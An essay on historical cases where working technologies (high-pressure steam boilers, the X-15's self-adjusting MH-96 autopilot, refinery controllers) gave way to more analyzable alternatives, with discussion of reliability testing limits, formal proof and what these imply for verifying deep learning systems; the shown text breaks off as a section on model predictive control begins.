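# Historical cases of a working technology being displaced by a more analyzable one, and what they imply for deep learning

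## What displacement on safety grounds means, and why testing alone falls short

When engineers replace a technology that works, it is usually because something cheaper or faster has come along. Less often, they replace it because nobody can show that it will keep working, and they choose an alternative whose behaviour they can calculate or prove. These cases are displacements on safety grounds. What is displaced can be a technology, a design method or a form of evidence, provided that it worked and had been the normal choice for that use. A system is analyzable when people can derive its relevant behaviour from a description of it, without relying on trials.

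Deep learning is the technique behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. Developers build such a system by adjusting the many numbers inside a large neural network until it performs well on data. The results are often very good, but the developers cannot tell from the numbers what the system will do next. Earlier engineers also relied on useful technologies they did not fully understand, such as steam boilers.

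### Steam boilers

James Watt and Matthew Boulton built steam engines that ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt refused to use higher pressures because he thought them too dangerous. After the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. These engines were more powerful and more economical, and they spread first on steamboats, where some of their boilers exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

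In her 1992 essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on accidents, told this story as a warning to software engineers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted it in 2021. Her main point is that boilers lagged behind engines. Engineers soon learned a great deal about steam in the cylinder, but very little about how pressure built up in the boiler or what corrosion did to the metal. They fitted safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The engineers had guessed at the cause of the explosions. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but the operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the valve.

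In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, spent six years on experiments into the causes of boiler explosions. The federal government paid for the apparatus, its first research grant for a technological subject. The experimenters tested the popular theories and found no support for one that blamed hydrogen, which water supposedly gave off when it touched red-hot iron. They also found that the gauge cocks crews used to check the water level gave misleading readings, as the historian John Burke recounted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). The Institute published guidelines for designing and building boilers and urged Congress to regulate them.

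The Steamboat Act of 1838 relied mainly on making owners liable for deaths. It set no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, because most people believed that owners' self-interest would protect passengers, and the explosions continued. After more disasters had killed hundreds, Congress passed the Act of 1852, which created the first US agency to regulate private enterprise, and steamboat accidents fell. The act didn't cover locomotive and factory boilers, which according to Leveson went on exploding. Owners of all these boilers had access to the same science, but only steamboats had a gatekeeper, meaning a party able to refuse a technology, such as a regulator, a customer or a firm's own management.

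Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the later nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice the population and an unknown number of extra boilers, but a 27-fold gap is hard to explain by size alone.

People kept using high-pressure steam despite all of this, but they changed how they designed, built and inspected boilers. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam and delayed it somewhat in England. His low-pressure engine was safer, but it was not a substitute for buyers who needed more power. A substitute here means an alternative that can do the same job at an acceptable cost and level of performance. Thomas Edison later campaigned against high-voltage electricity and also failed to stop it. The engineer Elihu Thomson shared Edison's worry but set out to design safety devices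 for high voltage, and Leveson judged this approach more practical for software too.

### Paradigms, and failures that theory predicts

Economists call the thing that changed a "technological paradigm". Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science and defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems, based on chosen scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm agree, mostly without discussing it, on which directions are worth exploring and what would count as an improvement. Costs and institutions help decide which paradigm wins. For questions of safety, the definition must also include checking, so a technical paradigm here means the shared way in which a field designs, builds and checks a kind of device at a given time.

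The long-range airliner, for example, has changed only incrementally over fifty years and is still a tube with swept wings, built mostly of aluminium (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015, *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*). Spinardi and Slayton looked at three radical innovations that would reduce fuel use, and found that the risks of leaving the familiar design had held each of them back.

Engineers abandon a technology most readily when it visibly fails, but they may also abandon one that still works because of what scientific theory predicts. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where science indicates that a working technology will fail under some future condition, or that a very different one would do much better. In the late 1920s, piston engines and propellers worked well and were still improving.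 But aerodynamic theory implied that streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, where a propeller would lose its efficiency because its tips would be moving faster than the aircraft. A few engineers therefore began work on jet engines before any propeller aircraft had reached that limit.

De Liso (2026) remarks in *Technological Paradigms, Sailing-Ship Effect, Presumptive Anomaly* that the idea is still known mainly to specialists. De Liso discusses it alongside the "sailing-ship effect", in which the makers of an old technology improve it because a new one threatens them. The two effects work against each other, since a predicted failure may start a search for a replacement, and that search may lead the old technology's makers to improve it and delay the failure.

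In Constant's case, the theory of flight was good enough to predict that propellers would fail, and roughly at what speed. Most safety arguments about software are weaker, because they rest on nobody being able to rule out a failure. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show when or how the software would fail. Boilers differed from both because they were killing people while the argument went on.

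### The device, the design method and the evidence

*Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes technologies as usually combining pieces of knowledge, procedures and artifacts. "Replacing" a technology can therefore mean several things, and conflating them causes much confusion.

Sometimes the device itself is replaced, as when jet engines took over from propellers on fast aircraft. Engineers may also keep the same kind of device but change how they design it, for example by calculating the thickness of a boiler plate from measured strengths instead of copying the last boiler that held. Or the device and the design method may both stay the same while the evidence for safety changes. An inspector who used to accept a boiler owner's good name may now require a pressure test, a change that passengers wouldn't notice.

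Proposals to replace deep learning are ambiguous in the same way. They may mean no longer using neural networks for some task, building them differently, or keeping them but demanding better proof of what they do. Historical cases might support one of these proposals and count against another.

None of the historical cases gives reason to expect a machine that theory explains completely. Dosi and Nelson quote the innovation scholar Keith Pavitt, who wrote that theory is seldom good enough to predict how an artifact will perform in operation, so firms still have to build and test costly prototypes. Engineers can nearly always analyze only particular behaviours, such as whether a shell will hold at a given pressure, and must test the rest.

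### How much a clean test record can show

A boiler shell that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will almost certainly hold at working pressure soon after the test, because stress rises steadily with pressure. Software tests provide no such margin. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because a number is too large for its storage or a comparison goes the other way. A tester who looks only at inputs and outputs can therefore only estimate the program's reliability statistically.

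Two 1993 papers worked out how far statistics can go in showing that software is reliable. Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* at NASA's Langley Research Center, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* at City University in London. A requirement that some equipment in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours prompted the London paper.

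The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−*rt*). A tester who has seen no failures wants to claim that the true rate is below *r*. The claim is safe if a clean run of that length would be very unlikely for a system as bad as *r*. Call the accepted chance of error *a*, set e^(−*rt*) equal to *a*, and solve for the time:

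*t* = −ln(*a*) / *r*

At 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the number of failure-free hours the tester needs is 3 divided by the failure rate. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | With one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
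| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing can establish the ordinary levels of reliability in the top half of the table. It falls short only in the bottom rows, and the figures there are best cases because they assume that test conditions match real use and that someone can recognise every wrong answer. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for the billion-hour target from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, and strictly they must restart the count of test hours.

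Reliability growth models are a possible way to avoid the restart, but reaching a very low failure rate can still take impractically long. They fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove one bug after another, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which at ten inputs a second allows fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs. On the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

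Redundancy could make a system far more reliable, but that gain depends on its components failing independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and the versions fail independently, the chance of a joint failure is about three in a trillion. Leveson and John Knight tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far too many joint failures for it to hold. Programmers seem to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Testers also can't check independence at the levels of reliability that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though the system would be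 over 300 times less reliable than the assumption implied.

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other knowledge, such as the developers' good record, can fill the gap. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and evidence revises it. An observer who starts with no real opinion about a system and then sees it run for some length of time without failing can conclude only that it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. An observer who starts out more confident can conclude more, but the extra confidence comes from the starting assumption. To believe after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must have put that chance at nearly a half (0.458 in their worked example) before the test began.

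Testing is feasible for some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day needs little more than a year of testing if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because flight controls take in ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one practically important case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore does not expect quantification to be practical everywhere.

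Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster, cheaper computers could now simulate enormous amounts of testing. But that testing is only convincing if the simulation resembles the real world and the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What a tester can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

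Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the rules for its use. For airliner software, the rules of the time set no numerical target for errors and instead prescribed good practice and documentation. Much of the evidence in such schemes is coverage, a measure of how much of a program, or of a list of situations, the tests have exercised. Full coverage is useful, but nobody knows how to convert it into failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach unsatisfactory because the rules implied a very low failure rate, but authorities settled for less when nobody could demonstrate one. Others thought the same difficulty justified leaving the number out. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 falls between these positions, highly recommending statistical testing for the most critical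 software while noting how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

### Specification, proof and neural networks

The alternative to sampling a program's behaviour is to reason about all of it at once. A program that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs, and testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. But its required behaviour is easy to state exactly, since the output must contain the same ten numbers as the input, in ascending order. Such a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do is called a specification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a design meets its specification under stated assumptions. A proof about the sorting program covers every input, including those nobody would think to test.

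A proof covers nothing outside the specification and the assumptions. If the specification had left out the words "the same ten numbers", a program that always printed one to ten would pass. Littlewood and Strigini list several assumptions that may fail, including the assumption that a formal specification matches what the engineers had in mind. A report from the US National Academies recommended that developers separate the few crucial properties from the desirable ones and make explicit claims about the crucial ones. This also keeps the proofs to a manageable size.

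Evidence on how well proof works in practice is thin. In 1992 Leveson asked whether formal methods led to fewer errors or safer programs, and pointed out that only experiments with human programmers could settle it. Nearly twenty years later Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Butler and Finelli's own argument also limits what can be shown about proof. If no experiment can measure failure rates of one in a billion hours, then no experiment can show that proof achieves them and redundancy does not. They concluded that engineers must choose between the two on other grounds.

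Both approaches are hard to apply to neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A computer sets the weights through training, so no programmer chooses them. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this for a very large number of examples.

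The description of such a system is complete in that every weight is on file, and anyone with the file can compute the output for a given input. Deriving what the network does for all inputs is much harder. With the function just mentioned, each unit is either on or off, and 300 units can in principle form about 2 × 10^90 patterns, each with its own formula for the output. Large networks have vastly more units than that. Often there is no specification either. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, which is why developers train networks on photographs. They therefore rely on tests, so the table above applies to them too, and testing must start over after each round of training.

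### Which cases to compare

To be useful for deep learning, a historical case needs an old technology that worked, a more analyzable alternative that took over at least part of its job, and a record that shows who made the decision and why. Seven episodes from the 1960s onward meet these criteria well enough. They concern the self-adjusting autopilot of the X-15 rocket plane, controllers in refineries and in aircraft collision avoidance, the shutdown software of Canada's Darlington reactor, processor arithmetic at Intel, flight software at Airbus, neural networks in medicine and lending, and the programming languages C and C++. Some episodes involved replacing the device itself, and others only the design method or the evidence relied on. Safety was the main reason for some of the changes and one reason alongside cost for others, and several of the changes remain incomplete.

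These seven cases are not a random sample. Organisations publish their successes, and a regulator's demand produces more documents than a quiet decision to change nothing. The cases can therefore illustrate how displacement happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

A list of successes also cannot show what caused them. If a powerful regulator stood behind every displacement on the list, we might infer that regulators bring displacements about. That inference would fail if equally powerful regulators were present where the more analyzable option lost, so the comparison has to include the losing cases. The steam engine already supplies one. Someone who studied only the Act of 1852 would learn that public alarm, sound experiments and a federal agency can reform a dangerous technology, but would miss that Watt's rivals' engines took over even though he had the safer engine,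 a great reputation and a correct prediction.

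## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot

The first of the seven cases concerns a single number inside an autopilot. Engineers could calculate that number before a flight or build a machine that searched for it during the flight. They tried both on the X-15, an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released the plane at about 45,000 feet. The pilot then fired the rocket engine, coasted upward and glided to a landing in California, usually about twelve minutes after release. The X-15 exceeded six times the speed of sound and reached 354,200 feet (108 kilometres), where there is almost no air.

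Two of the three X-15s had a conventional stabilising system, whose settings stayed fixed unless the pilot changed them. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a "self-adaptive" system from Honeywell in Minneapolis that adjusted its own settings throughout the flight. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

### Feedback gain

A stabilising system measures how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling or yawing, and moves the control surfaces to oppose any motion the pilot has not asked for. The gain is how far it moves them for a given rate of unwanted motion. With a gain of 0.5, an unwanted pitching motion of 2 degrees per second produces 1 degree of tail movement.

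How much good that does depends on the air. At the top of a flight the X-15's tail had almost nothing to push against, while lower down the oncoming air pressed on the aircraft with up to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain that suits thin air is too strong in thick air, because every correction arrives slightly late. Suppose, as a simplification, that the system corrects the error once per step, and let *K* be the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the tail. Then:

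error after one step = (1 − *K*) × error before

If *K* is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If *K* is 1.5, each correction overshoots, but the error still halves in size. At *K* = 2 the error flips from one side to the other without shrinking, and above 2 it grows. The gain at which the oscillation neither shrinks nor grows is called the critical gain. If the tail becomes ten times as effective and the gain does not change, *K* rises from 0.5 to 5 and the aircraft becomes unstable.

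The simplest remedy is to fix the gain at a level that is safe in thick air and accept weak steadying in thin air. In gain scheduling, a more refined method, engineers use a model of the aircraft to calculate a suitable gain for each of many flight conditions, and the system selects one in flight using measured speed and air pressure. In 1956 the US Air Force began studying a third option, a system that would find the gain by itself, without air measurements or an accurate model of the aircraft. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) lists freedom from both requirements among the advantages that flight tests had confirmed.

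### How the MH-96 set its gain

A control loop near its critical gain starts to oscillate at a predictable frequency. Honeywell's engineers designed the MH-96 to raise its gain until a small oscillation appeared, and then hold the gain there. This steadied the aircraft as strongly as possible at every moment, but left almost no margin before instability.

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, which they presented in 1968, described the mechanism. A filter passed only the part of the control signal near the expected frequency. A rectifier turned that part into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation. A circuit compared the voltage with a fixed reference, and small motors turned the gain down if the voltage was too high and up if it was too low. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008),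 put the comparison into a formula:

*y* = |*G* δ| − *k*

Here δ is the control signal, *G* is the filter and *k* is the threshold. The gain falls when *y* is positive and rises when *y* is negative. For example, if the threshold were 0.2 degrees, a filtered oscillation of 0.3 degrees would give *y* = 0.1, so the gain would fall. A filtered oscillation of 0.05 degrees would give *y* = −0.15, so the gain would rise.

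The formula does not include speed, altitude or the shape of the aircraft, so the designers did not need a good model of the aircraft. But the size of the oscillation was only an indirect measure of how close the loop was to instability. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the same frequency, and they lowered the gain when nothing was wrong. This usually did no harm, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Raising the gain too far was more dangerous. This could happen when a large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limit and the small, fast oscillation vanished from the measurement. The gain changer then responded as it would to a real drop in oscillation, raising the gain past the critical value.

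### The record before the accident

The MH-96 worked well. In 65 flights, including the last, Thompson and Welsh recorded only two persistent failures, each affecting one axis of motion. Technicians found eight more failed components, but none had affected performance in flight. In a simulator, the system also coped with changes in stability that made the aircraft unflyable without assistance.

Pilots rated the X-15-3 against the fixed-gain X-15s for each phase of flight, and the scores were close except in thin air. The MH-96 held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly a wobble dies out, at 0.5. The fixed-gain system let the ratio vary but kept it above 0.3 at reasonable air pressures, and pilots could not tell the difference there. They did notice a difference on re-entry, because the MH-96's higher gain removed most of the swinging before the heavy deceleration began. In an assessment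 NASA printed, an X-15 pilot called the X-15-3 "vastly superior" in re-entry and in the unpowered arc above the atmosphere.

Much of what that pilot praised had little to do with self-adjustment, including automatic attitude-hold modes, a well-designed side stick, and "rate command", in which the stick sets how fast the aircraft rotates. Engineers could build the hold modes and rate command into a fixed-gain system too. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the adaptive systems they had flown "offered no substantial improvement in handling qualities". That verdict is somewhat harsh given their own re-entry ratings, but it fits the rest of the flight.

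There had also been warnings on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so an extreme command in one could leave no control available for the other. NASA published the flight record of one of these incidents. The pilot had made only a modest pitch command, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and the tail was soon moving as fast as its actuators allowed.

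The 64 flights before the accident were too few to show that such a system was safe. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests in the previous section, 64 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about one in twenty flights, at 95% confidence.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr's timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc. Nobody had required the experimenters to test the equipment under flight conditions before installing it. The arcing sent electrical noise through the aircraft for almost three minutes. The noise got into the gain changer, which repeatedly cut the gains although the aircraft was nowhere near instability.

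In the lower atmosphere this would hardly have mattered. Above it, the X-15 steered with small rockets called reaction controls, which the MH-96 switched on and off according to its average gain. The designers had reasoned that a high gain meant thin air, so they set the rockets to come on when the gain rose to the 90% level and go off when it fell to the 60% level. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets were off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no cockpit light indicated this. By bad luck, they had just come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft seemed to respond.

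At 10:31:40 Adams began rocking the wings for one of the experiments. He banked further than planned, and the nose started drifting slowly to the right. Ground controllers kept assuring him that his heading was good. At 10:33:05 he switched to a separate stick on his left that controlled the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in its usual mode. His corrections therefore turned the aircraft further from its direction of travel. By the time he descended to 240,000 feet, the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

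Adams held the controls against the spin, and it stopped after three turns, near 120,000 feet, with the X-15 in an upside-down dive. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, so the gains had all risen to their maximum. The MH-96 should have lowered them again as the air thickened, but at 10:34:37 the pitch loop went unstable, and the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. This self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, used up the tail's whole capacity for movement, so Adams lost effective control in roll as well as pitch. Seventeen seconds later, less than five minutes after its release, the aircraft began to break up.

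### Whether flight data survived, and who was to blame

Recorded data from the crash are available, although Dydek and colleagues wrote that they were not and reconstructed events from the radio transcript. Thompson and Welsh had published curves from the flight showing altitude, pitch and roll angles, the movement of one tail actuator and the pitch gain. Barshi and colleagues also plotted the telemetry, the measurements the aircraft radioed to the ground. The telemetry was noisy while the motor was arcing, so *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses "reconstructed flight data". The 1971 NASA report that Dydek and colleagues used for their model of the MH-96 refers readers to Thompson and Welsh for details of the accident.

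The mistake affected what they simulated. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, although Thompson and Welsh describe no such loss. They also gave their model four controls (the engine, two tail surfaces and the rudder) and left out the reaction rockets, whose silent shutdown is central to the earlier account. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, spun and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had, but unlike the real one it never came out of the spin. The MH-96 could therefore have failed as it did in the simulation, but its actual failure was probably different.

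Thompson and Welsh put part of the blame on several design features, including slow actuators, shared tail surfaces and a mechanical link that let the pilot's commands overload the electronics. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Dydek and colleagues considered the underlying fault to be the MH-96's lack of a mathematical proof of stability.

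NASA's Engineering and Safety Center re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). Three members of that team, Barshi and colleagues, concluded in slides that the accident happened mainly because managers had let untested equipment aboard and because neither the aircraft's design nor ground control had alerted Adams to the trouble. They thought he could very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They counted the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor and attributed the aircraft's final destruction to the oscillation the autopilot produced.

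These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because losing control and breaking up were separate events. The electrical noise, the confusing display and the ground controllers' reassurances explain the spin at least as well as the MH-96 does. The break-up resulted from the way the MH-96 set its gain. Fixed-gain systems could oscillate too, and Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a mild limit cycle in the conventional X-15s. But the MH-96's gain rose to its maximum during the spin and stayed there as the air thickened, which could not have happened with a fixed gain.

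### Scheduled gains did not begin with the crash

Gain scheduling was already in use when Adams died, so the dates don't fit a story in which a self-adjusting machine killed a pilot and engineers then went back to gains they could calculate. The first Saturn V, which had a scheduled design, flew on 9 November 1967, six days before his death. The control system of today's Space Launch System, NASA's large Moon rocket, descends from that of the Saturn rockets.

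Thompson and Welsh noted with some surprise that operational aircraft were flying with adaptive control after the accident, and they asked whether those aircraft needed it. They based their advice on both its risks and its lack of benefit. Conventional systems had handled well at speeds above Mach 6, and engineers could schedule several gains where one was not enough. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, neither of which concerned the gain changer. The programme made eight more flights, all with fixed-gain aircraft because the only X-15 with an MH-96 was gone.

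Engineers' ability to check scheduled gains better explains why they were preferred for so long. At any one flight condition, a scheduled controller is linear (doubling the input doubles the output), so engineers can calculate its gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop oscillates, and its phase margin, the extra lag it could tolerate. In the simplified example above, a *K* of 0.5 has a gain margin of 4. An adaptive controller is nonlinear, so these calculations do not apply while it is adapting. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) called the inability to establish such margins the chief practical obstacle to adaptive control in aerospace.

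The crash thus coincided with a preference that had other causes, and it gave engineers a vivid reason to keep that preference. None of the accident accounts discussed here mentions an order against adaptive control. The case is also an incomplete displacement, because the MH-96 was standard equipment on only one research aircraft. The autopilot itself survived, with its sensors, feedback and moving tail, but the design method of having the machine find its gain by trial during flight lost ground.

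Scheduling has its own weakness. The model may be wrong, and then the margins calculated from it are wrong too. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three rockets lost in the 1990s after modelling errors. On the Conestoga, in 1995, engineers had misjudged the frequency at which the rocket would bend. The control system excited the bending and used up its hydraulic fluid counteracting it.

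### Proofs of stability, and the Rohrs counterexamples

By 1980 several research groups had proved certain adaptive controllers stable. These controllers followed different rules from the MH-96's. They compared the system's behaviour with that of an ideal model and adjusted their gains to reduce the difference. The proofs assumed the designer knew how complex the controlled system was, even if the exact numbers were unknown.

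Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT challenged that assumption in papers published between 1982 and 1985. In their best-known example, the designer's model has a single lag, but the real system has two more, much faster ones. This mistake is realistic because every physical device has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out. With a fixed gain, the system is stable up to a gain of about 17. Rohrs and colleagues then let an adaptive controller set the gain and added a steady oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second to the measurements. The controller responded to the oscillation as if it were a removable error, slowly raising the gain until it passed the limit and the system went unstable. The stability proof was correct, but it applied to a simpler system than the one in the simulation.

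Other researchers objected that the examples depended on unhelpful choices of input, and worked on repairs. Some stopped the adaptation whenever the error was small enough to be noise. Others put fixed bounds on how far the adjustable numbers could move. Dydek and colleagues used the second repair in their controller for a simulated X-15. The controller starts from gains scheduled at ten points along the flight path, computed by optimal control, a method that minimises a specified penalty. An adaptive part then adds corrections, and another term restrains them once they reach a set size.

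Dydek and colleagues' proof follows a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer finds a quantity that behaves like energy, in that it is zero when the error is zero and positive otherwise, and shows that it never grows under the controller. The errors then stay bounded in every case the assumptions cover, including cases nobody has simulated. When the simulated tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness, the new controller completed the flight and the simulated MH-96 did not. Dydek and colleagues also claimed that with modern controllers all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. Their evidence does not support this, because they never modelled the fault that the flight data show, and a stability proof could not have corrected Adams's reading of his instrument.

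### Adaptation returns within limits

NASA has since put adaptive control on a rocket designed to carry people. The Space Launch System keeps a scheduled controller and multiplies its output by an adaptive factor that normally stays near 1. Before limits and smoothing, the factor is

*k* = 1 + *a* − *b*

where *a* grows when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model, and *b* grows when the steering commands contain too much fast oscillation. VanZwieten and colleagues say that the X-15's gain changer inspired the second term. In the early version, engineers confined the factor to between 0.5 and 2. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is zero, the controller works 30% harder. If *a* is zero and *b* is 0.8, the formula gives 0.2, but the limit holds the factor at 0.5. One of the design rules reversed the MH-96's central idea, since the system must not raise its gain until oscillation begins.

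Some of the engineers who studied the accident also worked on the Space Launch System. ACGSC's *X 15 lecture agenda* describes Jeb Orr as technical lead of the 2014 reassessment and as a flight control specialist for the rocket.

The limits made the system much easier to analyze. Engineers could check whether any variation of the factor within its allowed range would make the rocket unstable, without predicting how the factor would move. A Lyapunov proof covered modified versions of the term that raises the gain and the term that pulls the factor back towards 1. VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no stability proof that applied to the term that lowers the gain, which descends from the MH-96. They instead used an approximate method, simulations of extreme conditions, and 95 test runs on an F/A-18 jet flown as a stand-in for the rocket. The main assessment took a team two years. The adaptive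 part has one bounded factor for each axis of motion, whereas training a neural network may set billions of numbers.

The Space Launch System first flew, uncrewed, on 16 November 2022. The adaptive factors generally stayed within 10% of 1. The main exception came while the booster rockets were burning out, when engineers had expected uneven thrust to trigger a response. The factor for roll varied more than the simulations had predicted, and engineers traced this to friction in the engine mountings that the pre-flight model had left out. The scheduled controller needed little adjustment on that flight, so the adaptive part has not yet been tested in the kind of emergency for which NASA added it.

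## Controllers computed from models: refineries and aircraft collision avoidance

The X-15's engineers had a handful of gains to set, but a refinery has hundreds of valves. In the 1960s, engineers tuned most of the valves' controllers by hand. These were mainly PID controllers, which each connect one measurement to one valve. A PID controller moves its valve according to the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and how fast the error is changing (derivative). An engineer adjusts three numbers until the loop settles well, without needing a model of the plant.

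Single control loops work poorly when they disturb one another or when the plant nears a limit. Engineers worked around this with selectors. A "low select", for example, passes on the smaller of two valve commands, so a pressure controller can take over from a flow controller before a vessel reaches its pressure limit. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, noted that engineers often had difficulty turning a plant's requirements into such a structure.

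Model predictive control replaced this layer of improvised overrides with a single calculation. The PID loops underneath stayed and usually took their targets from the new controller. Refineries therefore replaced a design method only in the middle layer of the control system.

### Predict, optimise, apply the first move, repeat

Jacques Richalet's group at the French company ADERSA and Charles Cutler's at Shell Oil developed the method independently in the 1970s. Cutler and his colleague Ramaker presented Shell's version in 1979. In both versions, engineers first slightly change the inputs of the running plant and record how each output responds. *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978) describes a refinery distillation column by 12 response curves of 30 points each, or 360 numbers in all. Richalet's group fitted those numbers to data, as developers do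 with a neural network. But the model is linear, so the effects of separate valve movements add up, and an engineer can plot each curve and see what it predicts.

At every step, the computer uses the model to predict the outputs over a stretch of future time called the horizon. It then looks for the series of valve movements with the lowest cost. In a simple version close to Shell's, the cost is

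*J* = Σ (*r* − *y*ᵢ)² + λ Σ (Δ*u*ᵢ)²

Here *r* is the target, *y*ᵢ is the predicted output *i* steps ahead, and Δ*u*ᵢ is the *i*th planned valve movement. The number λ sets the penalty for large movements. Later versions considered only plans that stayed within the plant's limits.

Suppose the outlet of a furnace is 10 degrees too cold. In the model, one extra unit of fuel warms it by 1 degree after one step and by 3 degrees after two, and then the temperature levels off. The controller looks two steps ahead, λ is 1, and the fuel setting can change by at most 2 units per step. If the controller adds *a* units now and *b* units at the next step, the cost is

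*J* = (10 − *a*)² + (10 − 3*a* − *b*)² + *a*² + *b*²

Without the limit, the optimal plan would be to add 3.85 units now and remove 0.77 at the next step. With the limit, the optimal plan is to add 2 units now and 2 more at the next step, which should leave the outlet 8 degrees too cold, then 2.

The controller adds the first 2 units of fuel and discards the rest of the plan. At the next measurement the outlet is only 7 degrees too cold, perhaps because the incoming oil was warm. The fuel already added will provide another 4 degrees, so the controller predicts a shortfall of 3 degrees if it adds no more. It solves the same problem again for a shortfall of 3 degrees instead of 10, and adds 1.15 units instead of the 2 in the old plan.

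### Why refiners adopted it

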